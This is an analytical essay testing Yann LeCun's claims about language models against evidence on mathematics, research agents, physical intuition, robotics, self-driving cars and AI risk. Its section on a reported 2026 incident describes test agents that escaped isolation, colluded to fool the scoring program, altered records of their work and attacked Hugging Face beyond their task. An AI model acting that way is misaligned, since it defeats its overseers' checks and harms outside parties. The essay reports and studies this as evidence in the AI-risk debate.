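On stage in Dubai in February 2024, LeCun said that language models "can't really invent anything, at least today" (originally reported in Observer's *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter*, 2024). He was answering stories that a chatbot could explain how to make a chemical or biological weapon. He argued that the models had learned from public data, so they couldn't tell anyone more than a search engine could. He expected that to change, and said that the models might give better information "some time in the future".

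This was a reasonable remark about chatbots in early 2024, but it was already wrong as a claim about all systems built from language models. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had published FunSearch in the journal Nature. FunSearch has a language model write short programs, runs and scores them, and gives the best ones back to the model to improve on.

The DeepMind researchers tried FunSearch on the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid so that no three of them lie on a line. In eight dimensions, with three positions in each, the grid has 6,561 points. The largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The language model didn't do this by itself, since most of its programs were useless and were discarded after scoring. But nobody had known of the larger set, so it can't have been in the public data, and anyone with a computer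 can confirm that it works.

Models have since become much better at mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch added the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. This is strong evidence against LeCun's slide about mathematics. It is weaker evidence about invention, because whoever sets such a problem already knows the answer.

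The largest claim to new mathematics came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with the announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model produced all of them. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim the previous month about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Outsiders can trust some of the manuscripts more than others.

Many of the manuscripts include a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a program can check every step. Anyone can run that check, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the logic. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript, and mathematicians have to decide whether the theorem is new and whether it matters. The other manuscripts are ordinary written proofs, and OpenAI warns that they may contain errors. Models write wrong proofs as fluently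 as right ones. One of Liu's examples, from the same year, is GPT-5.5 Pro's faulty proof about algebraic groups.

Mathematicians build new proofs largely out of old techniques. If that counts as invention, so should a model's theorem, even if the model only recombined what it had read. A stronger objection than recombination is that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because the question is precise, a wrong answer does no harm, and a proof either works or it doesn't. A model can try thousands of ideas, as FunSearch did, and keep the one that works. Most other research has no such quick way to tell a good idea from a bad one.

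### Research without an answer key

Agents do much worse when success is hard to define. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two research papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and people may be hard to please about their own questions, but the agents' trouble was clearly not with the programming.

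In its November tests, METR found the same weakness in other kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

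A likely reason is that companies train models by trial and error where a program can mark the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A program can't mark a new research direction, and it may take years to find out whether it was a good one. In the early days of GPT-4, a defender of LeCun predicted something similar in the comments on *Contra LeCun*. He thought that models would have most trouble where people don't think in public, because the training text would contain few examples of people making and correcting mistakes. He therefore expected forum posts to be easy for them and scientific papers to be much harder. His prediction describes where agents still struggle better than the formula he was defending.

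OpenAI's records of its own staff's work show that its agents are getting better at research tasks but still fail at many of them. The agents now complete 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026, in Russian). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 29 per cent of those that involved building environments for training and testing models, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

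Naam uses such records to argue that METR's charts badly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. By his estimate, extending METR's trend to current models would give almost nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure.

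Part of that gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the project. Naam accepts that an expert who knows the work might be as much as ten times faster. A task that takes an insider 16 minutes could therefore take one of METR's testers 2 hours and 40 minutes, which is still less than a third of nine hours. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed what they ask agents to do as the models improved. If they now hand over harder jobs, the success rates understate the progress, and that would partly explain Naam's finding that the real horizon is growing slowly. His figures are good evidence that METR's horizons don't carry over directly to everyday work, but weaker evidence about how fast the models are improving.

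People still supply most of the ideas, even in the companies that use AI most. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026, in Spanish) reports that researchers used the models mainly as assistants. The measure of improvement also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gains. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated that estimate as very weak evidence.

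Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

OpenAI researchers said people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who work on post-training and safety credited people with all of them. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed parts of the design together with Codex, the company's programming agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than Codex at judging which ideas were worth pursuing, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

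## How have the claims about the physical world held up?

None of those tests required a system to handle physical objects. LeCun has long argued that language models fail when it comes to the physical world, and in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, he made a testable prediction about this.

### The object on the table

On Lex Fridman's podcast, he also said that the most intelligent systems had less common sense than a house cat. He said it's obvious that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so a machine that learned only from text would never know it, even if it was a "GPT-5000".

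People often repeat LeCun's claim in a broader form. He claimed that this particular kind of fact is missing from text. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, for example, that LeCun had said even GPT-5000 wouldn't be able to reason about physical interactions, and that GPT-4 did so with ease a year later.

He was wrong about that too. GPT-4 gets the question right, and physics textbooks are full of the same problem, usually with a crate on the back of an accelerating lorry. The crate moves with the lorry as long as the acceleration is no more than *μg*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and *μ* measures how well the two surfaces grip. If *μ* is 0.3, the crate slides when the acceleration exceeds about 2.9 metres per second squared. An object on a table likewise slides if the table accelerates too quickly.

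One correct answer is weak evidence, though, because transcripts of the interview are online and later models may have read LeCun's own explanation of his example. It's more informative to change the question, for instance by putting a marble on the table or jerking the table sharply. A model that correctly predicts when the object gets left behind has learned more than LeCun's explanation.

In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes LeCun as saying that an intelligent system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and that language models are "completely incapable of doing this". A correct answer about what happens when somebody pushes a table contradicts this claim, one of his stronger ones, because it is a prediction of that kind, if only in words.

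But even a perfect explanation wouldn't show that a robot could move the table without breaking anything. The formula doesn't give the value of *μ* for this vase on this table. The robot has to estimate it from camera images, choose how hard to push, notice if the vase starts to slip, and slow down within a fraction of a second. Knowing the formula isn't enough to do this, and waiters carrying trays manage without it. LeCun made this better argument, using the example of grabbing an object, when he returned to Fridman's podcast in March 2024.

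### What is left of the falling pen

In a 2026 BBC interview, LeCun balanced a pen on its tip and said that a language model would try to give a single prediction of how the pen would fall, according to DCNews, a Romanian site that reported on the interview.

The model's prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next token. The network computes a score *zᵢ* for each token *i*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities, *pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)*. If the text so far is "The pen fell towards the", a good model might give "north", "south", "east" and "west" equal probabilities, and the software would pick one at random.

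LeCun explained this well himself in 2022, when he gave Fridman the sentence "the cat is chasing the blank in the kitchen". Only a few words make sense there, and he said that a long list of numbers can represent the uncertainty. But he complained that models fill in several blanks independently. In a sentence about one animal chasing another across the savannah, the first might be a lion or a cheetah and the second a zebra or a gazelle, but cheetahs chase smaller animals than lions do. The criticism is fair for models that fill in all the blanks at once, but a chatbot writes from left to right, so once it has written "cheetah" it can make "gazelle" more likely.

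His argument is stronger for video, because nobody can list every possible next frame. But engineers can get around this by cutting each frame into patches, turning each patch into one of a limited set of tokens, and predicting the tokens one after another, as in text.

The better objection is that most of what a pixel-predicting model has to predict doesn't matter. A small frame of 256 by 256 has 65,536 pixels. Suppose each pixel flickers at random between two shades. Even a perfect model then gets a penalty of one bit per pixel (the same as for predicting a fair coin toss), or 65,536 bits a frame. A model that also gives even odds on whether the pen will fall gets just one more bit. Training can still teach it that pens fall, since that bit is the only part of the penalty it can reduce, but it is a tiny part of the total. A JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of the scene, can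 ignore the flicker. This suggests that predicting pixels is a wasteful way to learn physics, not that it can't work. Tests on video give some idea of how much the difference matters.

### Tests of physical intuition

The closest test of LeCun's claims is IntPhys 2, which Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025. It borrows the method psychologists use with infants and cats, who may look longer at impossible events. The researchers made matched clips with a video-game engine. In one clip, a ball might roll behind a screen and come out the other side, while in its twin it never reappears. The clips cover four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape and colour, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through each other.

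A model that predicts video passes if the impossible clip differs more from its predictions than the possible one does. The researchers asked chatbots that accept video whether each clip was plausible. People were nearly perfect, while the models, including Meta's own, scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

That was a disappointment for LeCun's approach, which had done well on an easier test. In February 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues reported that V-JEPA, a model trained only on video, picked out the impossible clip 98 per cent of the time on the original IntPhys. Models that predict pixels and chatbots that accept video did little better than chance. This is good evidence that a model can learn some intuitive physics by watching, and that it learns faster by predicting abstract features. But the original clips are simple, and the ability didn't carry over to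 the more cluttered scenes of IntPhys 2.

Another Meta test, published the same month as IntPhys 2, makes it harder for models to succeed using superficial clues. A model answers the same question about two nearly identical videos. The correct answers are opposite, and the model has to get both right. People scored 92.9 per cent and the best openly available model scored 40.2 per cent, while random guessing would score 25 per cent.

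These scores are from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. The gap between text and video in the CogGym results suggests that video was still a weak point in 2026.

Physics-IQ tests models that generate video. Saman Motamed, Robert Geirhos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published it in January 2025. They filmed 66 real experiments, such as one object knocking over another or a liquid pouring, twice each from three angles. The model is given the beginning of a video and has to generate the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos. People can't produce videos from their heads, so the baseline is the two recordings of each experiment. A score of 100 means the model's video is as close to the real one as a second recording would be.

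The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. This supports LeCun's view that making attractive video is a long way from understanding the physics.

By October 2025 the winning entry in a Physics-IQ competition had reached 62.6. The score had doubled in nine months, which doesn't look like a dead end, but the winning system relied partly on the kind of model LeCun advocates. It had an ordinary video generator produce many candidates, and used V-JEPA 2, the next model in Meta's series, to favour those closest to that model's predictions. The generator could already produce more realistic motion than it usually did, and V-JEPA 2 was better at recognising it, so the two approaches may work best together.

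### What the JEPA models have done

V-JEPA 2 came out in June 2025, after training on more than a million hours of video. Its development follows a view LeCun gave in 2022, when Fridman asked him whether YouTube had enough raw data to learn how to be a cat. LeCun thought so, given some selection. He added that a machine would also need to act in the world, at least to learn what its actions cause.

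After the videos, the researchers trained V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that can plan, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, according to the abstract on Language Log. They then ran it on robot arms in two other labs without collecting any data there. They gave it a picture of the goal, and it searched for the movements that would end closest to that picture, planning again after each one.

V-JEPA 2 picked up an object and put it in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, depending on the object. That is impressive for so little practice. But each movement took about 16 seconds to plan. The researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages and had to find a camera position that worked. A later version, V-JEPA 2.1, raised the grasping success rate by 20 percentage points, according to the March 2026 paper that introduced it.

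LeWorldModel, also from March 2026, shortens the delay. Agenda Digitale's *World model su GPU* reports that it has only 15 million weights and makes a plan in 0.98 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for an earlier model of the same kind. It succeeded in 86 to 96 per cent of attempts at tasks such as pushing a block into position. It describes each image with just 192 numbers, from which researchers could read the positions and speeds of objects. Its measure of surprise rose when an object jumped from one place to another. However, its makers say that it plans only about five steps ahead and has worked only in simulation, according to 鉅亨網's *楊立昆對了？*.

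On 29 October 2026 LeCun and his frequent collaborator Balestriero published *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, which some people took as proof that LeCun had been right all along. The paper studies the idea that AI systems trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, come to represent the world in the same way. To measure this, Balestriero and LeCun take 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the ten others that an image model places nearest to it, and the ten captions that a text model places nearest to its caption. The score is the share of pictures in the first list whose captions are in the second. Random lists would score about 0.01.

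Their JEPA for text, which has 109 million weights, scored 0.184. The best language model they tested, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154, although it is 660 times as large and was trained on more than 100 times as much text. They attribute the difference to the training pairs. The JEPA learned to give two captions of the same scene the same description. Next-token prediction, by their analysis, pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, so a lot of what the model learns is about wording.

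Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reported the result as a claim that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a much larger language model. By this measure it does, but both scores are low, with fewer than two of the ten neighbours matching on average. The small model also learned from text alone, which is awkward for LeCun, who says that text contains too little about the world.

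The paper's main comparisons don't test physics or robots, and its theory leaves out the JEPAs a robot needs, which predict the result of an action. Balestriero and LeCun also note that a model matches captions best if it ignores the camera's viewpoint, whereas "a world model that acts through a camera must track its viewpoint". So some of what helps their model match captions would make it bad at controlling a robot.

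*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), posted in November, gives an idea of how far text and vision models agree. It describes experiments that push a model towards a concept by changing its internal activity. When the change is taken from another model, and one of the two learned only from text and the other only from images, it has 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own version. Language models seem to share only a minority of what vision models know.

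### Cars without drivers

At the RAISE Summit in July 2026, LeCun said that there were no Level 5 self-driving cars, The Next Web reports. That is true, but the standard is very high, because a Level 5 car must be able to drive anywhere a person can. A Level 4 car also drives with nobody at the wheel, but only within limits its operator sets, such as certain cities.

LeCun made a much bolder claim in 2022, when he told Fridman that even millions of hours of simulated practice couldn't teach a self-driving car to drive itself properly. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had already been carrying passengers around the Phoenix suburbs without a driver since 2020. It says it gave more than 14 million rides in 2025. Its own staff studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on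 the same kinds of roads. Waymo chose the comparison, but American companies have to report such crashes to the regulator, so outsiders can check much of the data.

The cars still cope badly with some unusual situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in just over 3,000 vehicles after some of them drove past stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco put the traffic lights out, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions that a teenage driver could probably have handled, even without having seen a power cut before. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm, and that these requests had piled up.

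LeCun's other point about cars is that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. That figure is too low for many places. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer had to log 50 supervised hours for a Florida licence. Britain's driving agency puts the average at 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of practice. New drivers aren't very good either. American teenagers have almost three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers of 20 and over.

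Still, these corrections are far too small to close the gap. Sixty-seven hours at 30 miles an hour is about 2,000 miles. Waymo's cars had covered about 20 million miles on public roads, and billions in simulation, when the company opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. London-based Wayve starts from a more general system, but by its own account it needed about 500 hours of American driving data to adapt one that had learned in Britain, while most British drivers who hire a car in Florida adjust in an afternoon.

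LeCun's explanation is that a 17-year-old has spent about 100,000 waking hours learning how objects move. He told Fridman that a person driving beside a cliff knows without trying it that turning towards the edge would be a mistake, while a machine that learns purely by trial and error has to go over the edge thousands of times to learn this. That is a good explanation of why people need so little practice. V-JEPA 2 was also trained through long watching and short practice, but moving a cup is much easier than driving.

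### Robots that do chores

Home robots are further behind than self-driving cars. According to DCNews's account of the BBC's July 2026 report, humanoid robots improve every year, but training them to iron clothes or load a dishwasher safely is still difficult and expensive.

Demonstration videos can be misleading, because companies choose which attempts to show and a person may be controlling the robot. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried 1X's Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, in October 2025, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset operated it for everything she saw. The robot still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Since a person was supplying the common sense, the robot's body was evidently part of the reason it was so slow, and better AI alone wouldn't have fixed that.

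In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested the AI more directly, using π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls robot arms from pictures and instructions in everyday language. They ran more than 300 trials in their own lab on tasks they had chosen. Without extra training, the model succeeded at simple tasks about 20 to 50 per cent of the time. Rewording an instruction could make it succeed every time at a task it had always failed.

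Longer chores are harder. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 complete household chores in a realistic simulation and gave entrants 200 recorded demonstrations by people of each one. The winning system scored 26 per cent, including partial credit for unfinished chores. A robot that does a new chore when asked would need to do much better without any demonstrations of it.

LeCun blames the language models. He told the BBC that they are "largely hopeless for robotics", as Daily Observer quotes him. On their own they probably are, but many of the best robot systems, including the BEHAVIOR winner, start from a model trained on text and images. Google DeepMind measured the benefit in 2023 with RT-2, which turned such a model into a robot controller by having it write movements as tokens. In situations the robot hadn't met in training, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent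 for an earlier model without that background. It could pick out the toy dinosaur when someone asked for the extinct animal. But Google DeepMind found that the web knowledge didn't teach it any new movements, only new uses for the ones in its robot data. That limit is close to what LeCun would expect, but "largely hopeless" understates how much the training on text and images helped.

### Where the cat is still ahead

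The comparison with a cat is partly out of date on agility. In January 2022, the month of LeCun's interview, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that their four-legged robot ANYmal had climbed 120 metres up a Swiss hiking trail in 31 minutes without falling, four minutes faster than the recommended time for people. It had learned to walk in simulation by trial and error, the method that LeCun calls extremely inefficient. That inefficiency matters less in simulation, where thousands of robots can practise at once and falls do no damage.

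But ANYmal's makers had given it the task and the route, so it wasn't working out what to do on the mountain. LeCun's claim in the summer of 2026 was about being "smart", and the evidence from homes and laboratories mostly supports him on that. A cat in an unfamiliar kitchen finds its way to the top of the fridge without calibration or demonstrations of that kitchen. No robot in these trials could combine seeing, planning and moving like that in a new place. LeWorldModel's five steps of planning are a start, but they work in a simulated world that contains little more than the task.

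The comparison fails when people extend it from robots to AI in general. A language model can explain when the vase will slide off the table, which no cat can do, though a robot that runs on the same model may still knock the vase over. Waymo's cars are a different exception, because they act in the physical world and drive among traffic and pedestrians more safely than most people do. They rely on detailed maps, expensive sensors and an enormous amount of practice at one job, so they show that a machine can be useful and reliable in the physical world without learning the way a cat does.

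## Does it follow that AI is not dangerous?

Suppose LeCun is right that no machine understands the physical world as well as a house cat. It takes several more steps to conclude that people needn't worry about AI, and he doesn't usually spell them out. Here is one way to fill them in.

1. Today's AI systems lack abilities that a cat has, such as understanding the physical world and planning.
2. A system that lacks those abilities can't do catastrophic harm.
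3. The gap between AI and animals, and later between AI and people, will close slowly and in plain view.
4. So the work of making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) safe can wait until somebody has a design for it.

The autocomplete image leads to the argument that a language model only predicts text, a system that only predicts text has no goals, and a system without goals can't act against people. Andreessen's toaster comparison fits this argument better than LeCun's cat comparison, because LeCun expects engineers to give AI goals and thinks they will choose safe ones.

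Either argument could fail without AI being dangerous, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

### LeCun's case

LeCun's May 2024 post about the house cat, reprinted by Decision Management Community, also compared AI to aviation. He imagined someone in 1925 insisting on the urgent need to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers "at near the speed of the sound over the oceans". He argued that it would have been hard to make such planes safe before anyone had invented the turbojet, but that people can now cross half the world on two engines in complete safety because of decades of careful engineering, with no "magical recipe". He expected AI to take years to get as smart as cats, and more years to get as smart as people.

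LeCun made the case most fully in March 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said that engine makers such as General Electric don't have a separate group for turbojet safety, because a better turbojet is also a safer one. He expects engineers to improve AI's guardrails in the same way, by correcting them whenever a system does something unexpected. He called it "ridiculous" to think that getting them slightly wrong would kill everyone.

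He also expects plenty of warning. He thinks progress will come in steps, through systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot, rather than from someone discovering the secret of superintelligence and turning on a machine that takes over the world. In his estimate, human-level AI is at least a decade away and "probably much more". Many groups will build these systems, and news of each breakthrough will spread quickly. If one system goes rogue, people can use the others against it, or as he put it, "my smart AI police against your rogue AI".

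LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He is answering the fear that smarter machines will push humans aside, as smarter species have often done to others. He says the wish evolved in social animals such as baboons, wolves and humans. Orangutans aren't social and don't have it, although he considers them almost as smart as people. A machine would have it only if somebody built it in, and engineers have good reasons to make machines submissive instead. On X he has compared future AI to the staff of politicians, who are often smarter than their boss and mostly don't want the boss's job.

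In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss what human-level AI would mean for scientists. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every field, but he thinks "we will still be their boss" and will go on telling them what to work on.

If he is right, strict rules now would prevent little harm and could do a lot of damage. He told Fridman that he sees the concentration of power in a few companies' private AI systems as a much bigger danger than anything else. If governments restrict access to AI for fear of terrorists, he argued, those companies will control what everybody reads. His examples of what would be lost included a project to make Meta's Llama 2 speak all 22 of India's official languages and another to bring medical information in local languages to people in Senegal, which has very few doctors.

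By September 2026 LeCun was arguing against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had called for the industry to slow its race to build the most advanced models. According to Alliancy, LeCun said at Sciences Po that only an AI superior to humans could cause the dangers Amodei describes, and that language models are far from that. He accepted that such an AI will probably appear eventually, but not within three years. He called widespread cyberattacks and bioterrorism run by a superhuman AI unrealistic in the short term. He does want the uses of AI in fields such as health and transport to be regulated through those fields' existing rules.

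A month later he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news site inews24 (2026).

Some other senior researchers agree with much of this. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a "science-fiction term" in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf's (2026) interview with him for the French newspaper Libération. He doesn't mind people discussing it, but thinks making it the main topic does great harm. He attributes much of the alarm to naive 25-year-olds who have never worked on real products for real people. That may describe some AI company staff, but it doesn't describe Yoshua Bengio, LeCun's fellow Turing Award winner.

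### Which abilities does harm require?

The weakest step in the cat argument is the claim that a system without a cat's abilities can't do catastrophic harm, and LeCun has supplied the best reason to doubt it. He told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of skills, so nobody can say that one thing is more intelligent than another overall. He told Manyika that human intelligence is specialised too, since a $30 gadget can beat people at chess. That gadget lacks a cat's abilities, and a system that also lacks them might still be very good at breaking into computers. Whether a system can do a particular kind of harm depends on whether it has the skills that harm requires.

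LeCun's argument works best for biological and chemical weapons. He told Fridman that having instructions for a weapon is very different from building one. He compared building a weapon to building a rocket engine, where even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions will blow up a dozen before one works. Laboratory work takes practical skill, so a language model's poor grasp of the physical world protects people here. It protects them less if the person asking already has the skill and lacks only the knowledge.

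Computer attacks are different because they don't involve handling physical objects. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

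Astra was the first model OpenAI had put at this level. In tests led by experts, it found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and built working attacks from them. OpenAI warned that criminals could misuse a model with these skills, and that the model could do damage nobody had asked for.

OpenAI wrote the definition and ran the tests, so outsiders have to take some of this on trust. It has an interest in seeming to have powerful models, although the classification also led it to delay parts of Astra's development and release and to restrict access to the most advanced features. The same skill helps defenders find and fix flaws before criminals do. The rating describes what Astra can do without its usual restrictions, not harm it has done. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around those restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per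 cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A company has judged that one of its language models can do serious damage to computer systems, which doesn't require understanding the physical world as well as a cat does. LeCun said at Sciences Po that AI would have to be superior to humans to be dangerous. That may be right about a takeover of the world, but it doesn't follow that a criminal needs a superhuman AI to shut down a hospital's computers.

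### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Hundreds of them ended up attacking a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI then let two outside researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine what the agents had done.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days, and about 700 later took part in the attack.

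Some of the test tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually working on one of those. They organised joint projects to fool the program that scored the tests. The attack grew out of these projects, and its main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to find things out for the group. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated contained alterations, all small.

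The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long records to examine. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say the report discloses any other removal that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their experiments.

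LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, and he wasn't worried by this incident either. He blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained the agents (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do, that the sandboxes were horribly designed, and that such incidents are totally preventable (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, in Italian).

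He has a good point about the sandboxes. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack. But he is wrong that the agents did exactly what people asked. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and joined in anyway.

The sandboxes are also only part of the explanation. OpenAI later ran the hardest tasks from the same tests in a simulated environment, with decoys to catch agents that tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. The conditions were the same, so the difference came from the models. This is OpenAI's own test of a model it was about to release, and Astra may behave less well elsewhere. But if the result holds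 up, a model's training affects whether it tries to break out, so developers have to pay attention to training as well as to the sandbox.

None of the agents needed to understand the physical world, and they had substitutes for some of the other abilities LeCun credits to cats. Their messages served as shared memory, and assigning tasks across hundreds of agents is a form of planning. So the attack is evidence that a group of language models can do real harm without an animal's abilities, or at least without an animal's versions of them.

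The incident is weak evidence about whether people could lose control of AI altogether. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July. The agents' goal was a test score, and the investigators describe no plan for anything beyond it. To take power over a country, a group of agents would also need money, electricity and people's cooperation, and would have to keep all three after its opponents noticed. Nobody has seen AI systems do anything close to that.

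We don't know how much further these agents might have gone. The Decoder reports that METR's list of what investigators should find out after such incidents includes whether an agent would have done something more severe in different circumstances, whether developers can trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and whether their planned fixes address its cause. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal view from one of the three investigators, calls the attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last one. LeCun could accept that it was a warning shot, since his approach depends on learning from failures.

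### Can safety work wait?

In his comparison with 1925, he wrote as though no aircraft had yet crossed the Atlantic non-stop, but John Alcock and Arthur Brown had done it in 1919. More importantly, governments were working on air safety before jets existed. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the US government the job of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft.

The first jet airliner, the British Comet, supports both sides of the argument. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, killing everyone on board, because repeated pressurisation had weakened the metal of the cabin. Engineers in 1925 could hardly have solved that problem, which fits LeCun's argument. But authorities could ground the plane and investigators could find the fault because people had set up those institutions before the problem appeared.

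Jets are also a convenient example because people remember them as a worry that turned out well. Leaded petrol, another technology of 1925, turned out badly. In May of that year the US Surgeon General held a conference on it, after workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning. Some doctors warned that the exhaust would harm the public. A committee found no good grounds for a ban, and American cars went on burning leaded petrol for decades. This doesn't show that AI resembles lead, but anyone who argues from past technologies has to count the harmful ones too.

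The case for starting early is that preparation may take longer than the warning allows. If preparing for a dangerous kind of AI takes five years and clear signs of it appear two years ahead, people who wait for the signs will be three years late. LeCun's comparison with jets strengthens this argument, since he says that they took decades to make safe. He answers that those decades came after the invention, and that nobody can make a machine safe before there is "a hint of a design".

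That is partly right, because nobody can test the guardrails of a system that doesn't exist. But people can already develop ways to contain agents, monitor them and investigate accidents, and much of that work would still be useful if the design changed. OpenAI had to do some of it in a hurry. After the July attack, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and held back its largest run until 28 August. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the attack and the early evidence about Astra had made this work more urgent.

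In the Wall Street Journal profile, which Slashdot excerpts, Bengio replied to LeCun that he hopes LeCun is right but that "we need governments involved". Bengio only has to show that LeCun might be wrong. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that dangerous AI comes early, and that being unprepared would do 100 units of damage. If early work has a chance *u* of preventing the damage, it saves 0.2 × *u* × 100, or 20*u*, on average. Work that costs 1 unit is worth doing if *u* is more than 5 per cent. A policy that does 30 units of damage, perhaps because it leaves three companies in charge of AI, isn't worth it even if it is certain to succeed.

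LeCun's worry about concentrated power is therefore a much better objection to heavy licensing than to research, outside inspections or a duty to report accidents. To reject these lighter measures too, he would have to think that early work is almost useless or that the chance of needing it is tiny. With these numbers, even work that was certain to succeed would be a waste only if that chance were 1 per cent or less. "Zero concerns" is consistent with a chance that low, but his arguments don't justify so much confidence. He has been wrong about what language models couldn't do, and, as he often points out, people who predicted human-level AI too early have been wrong too.

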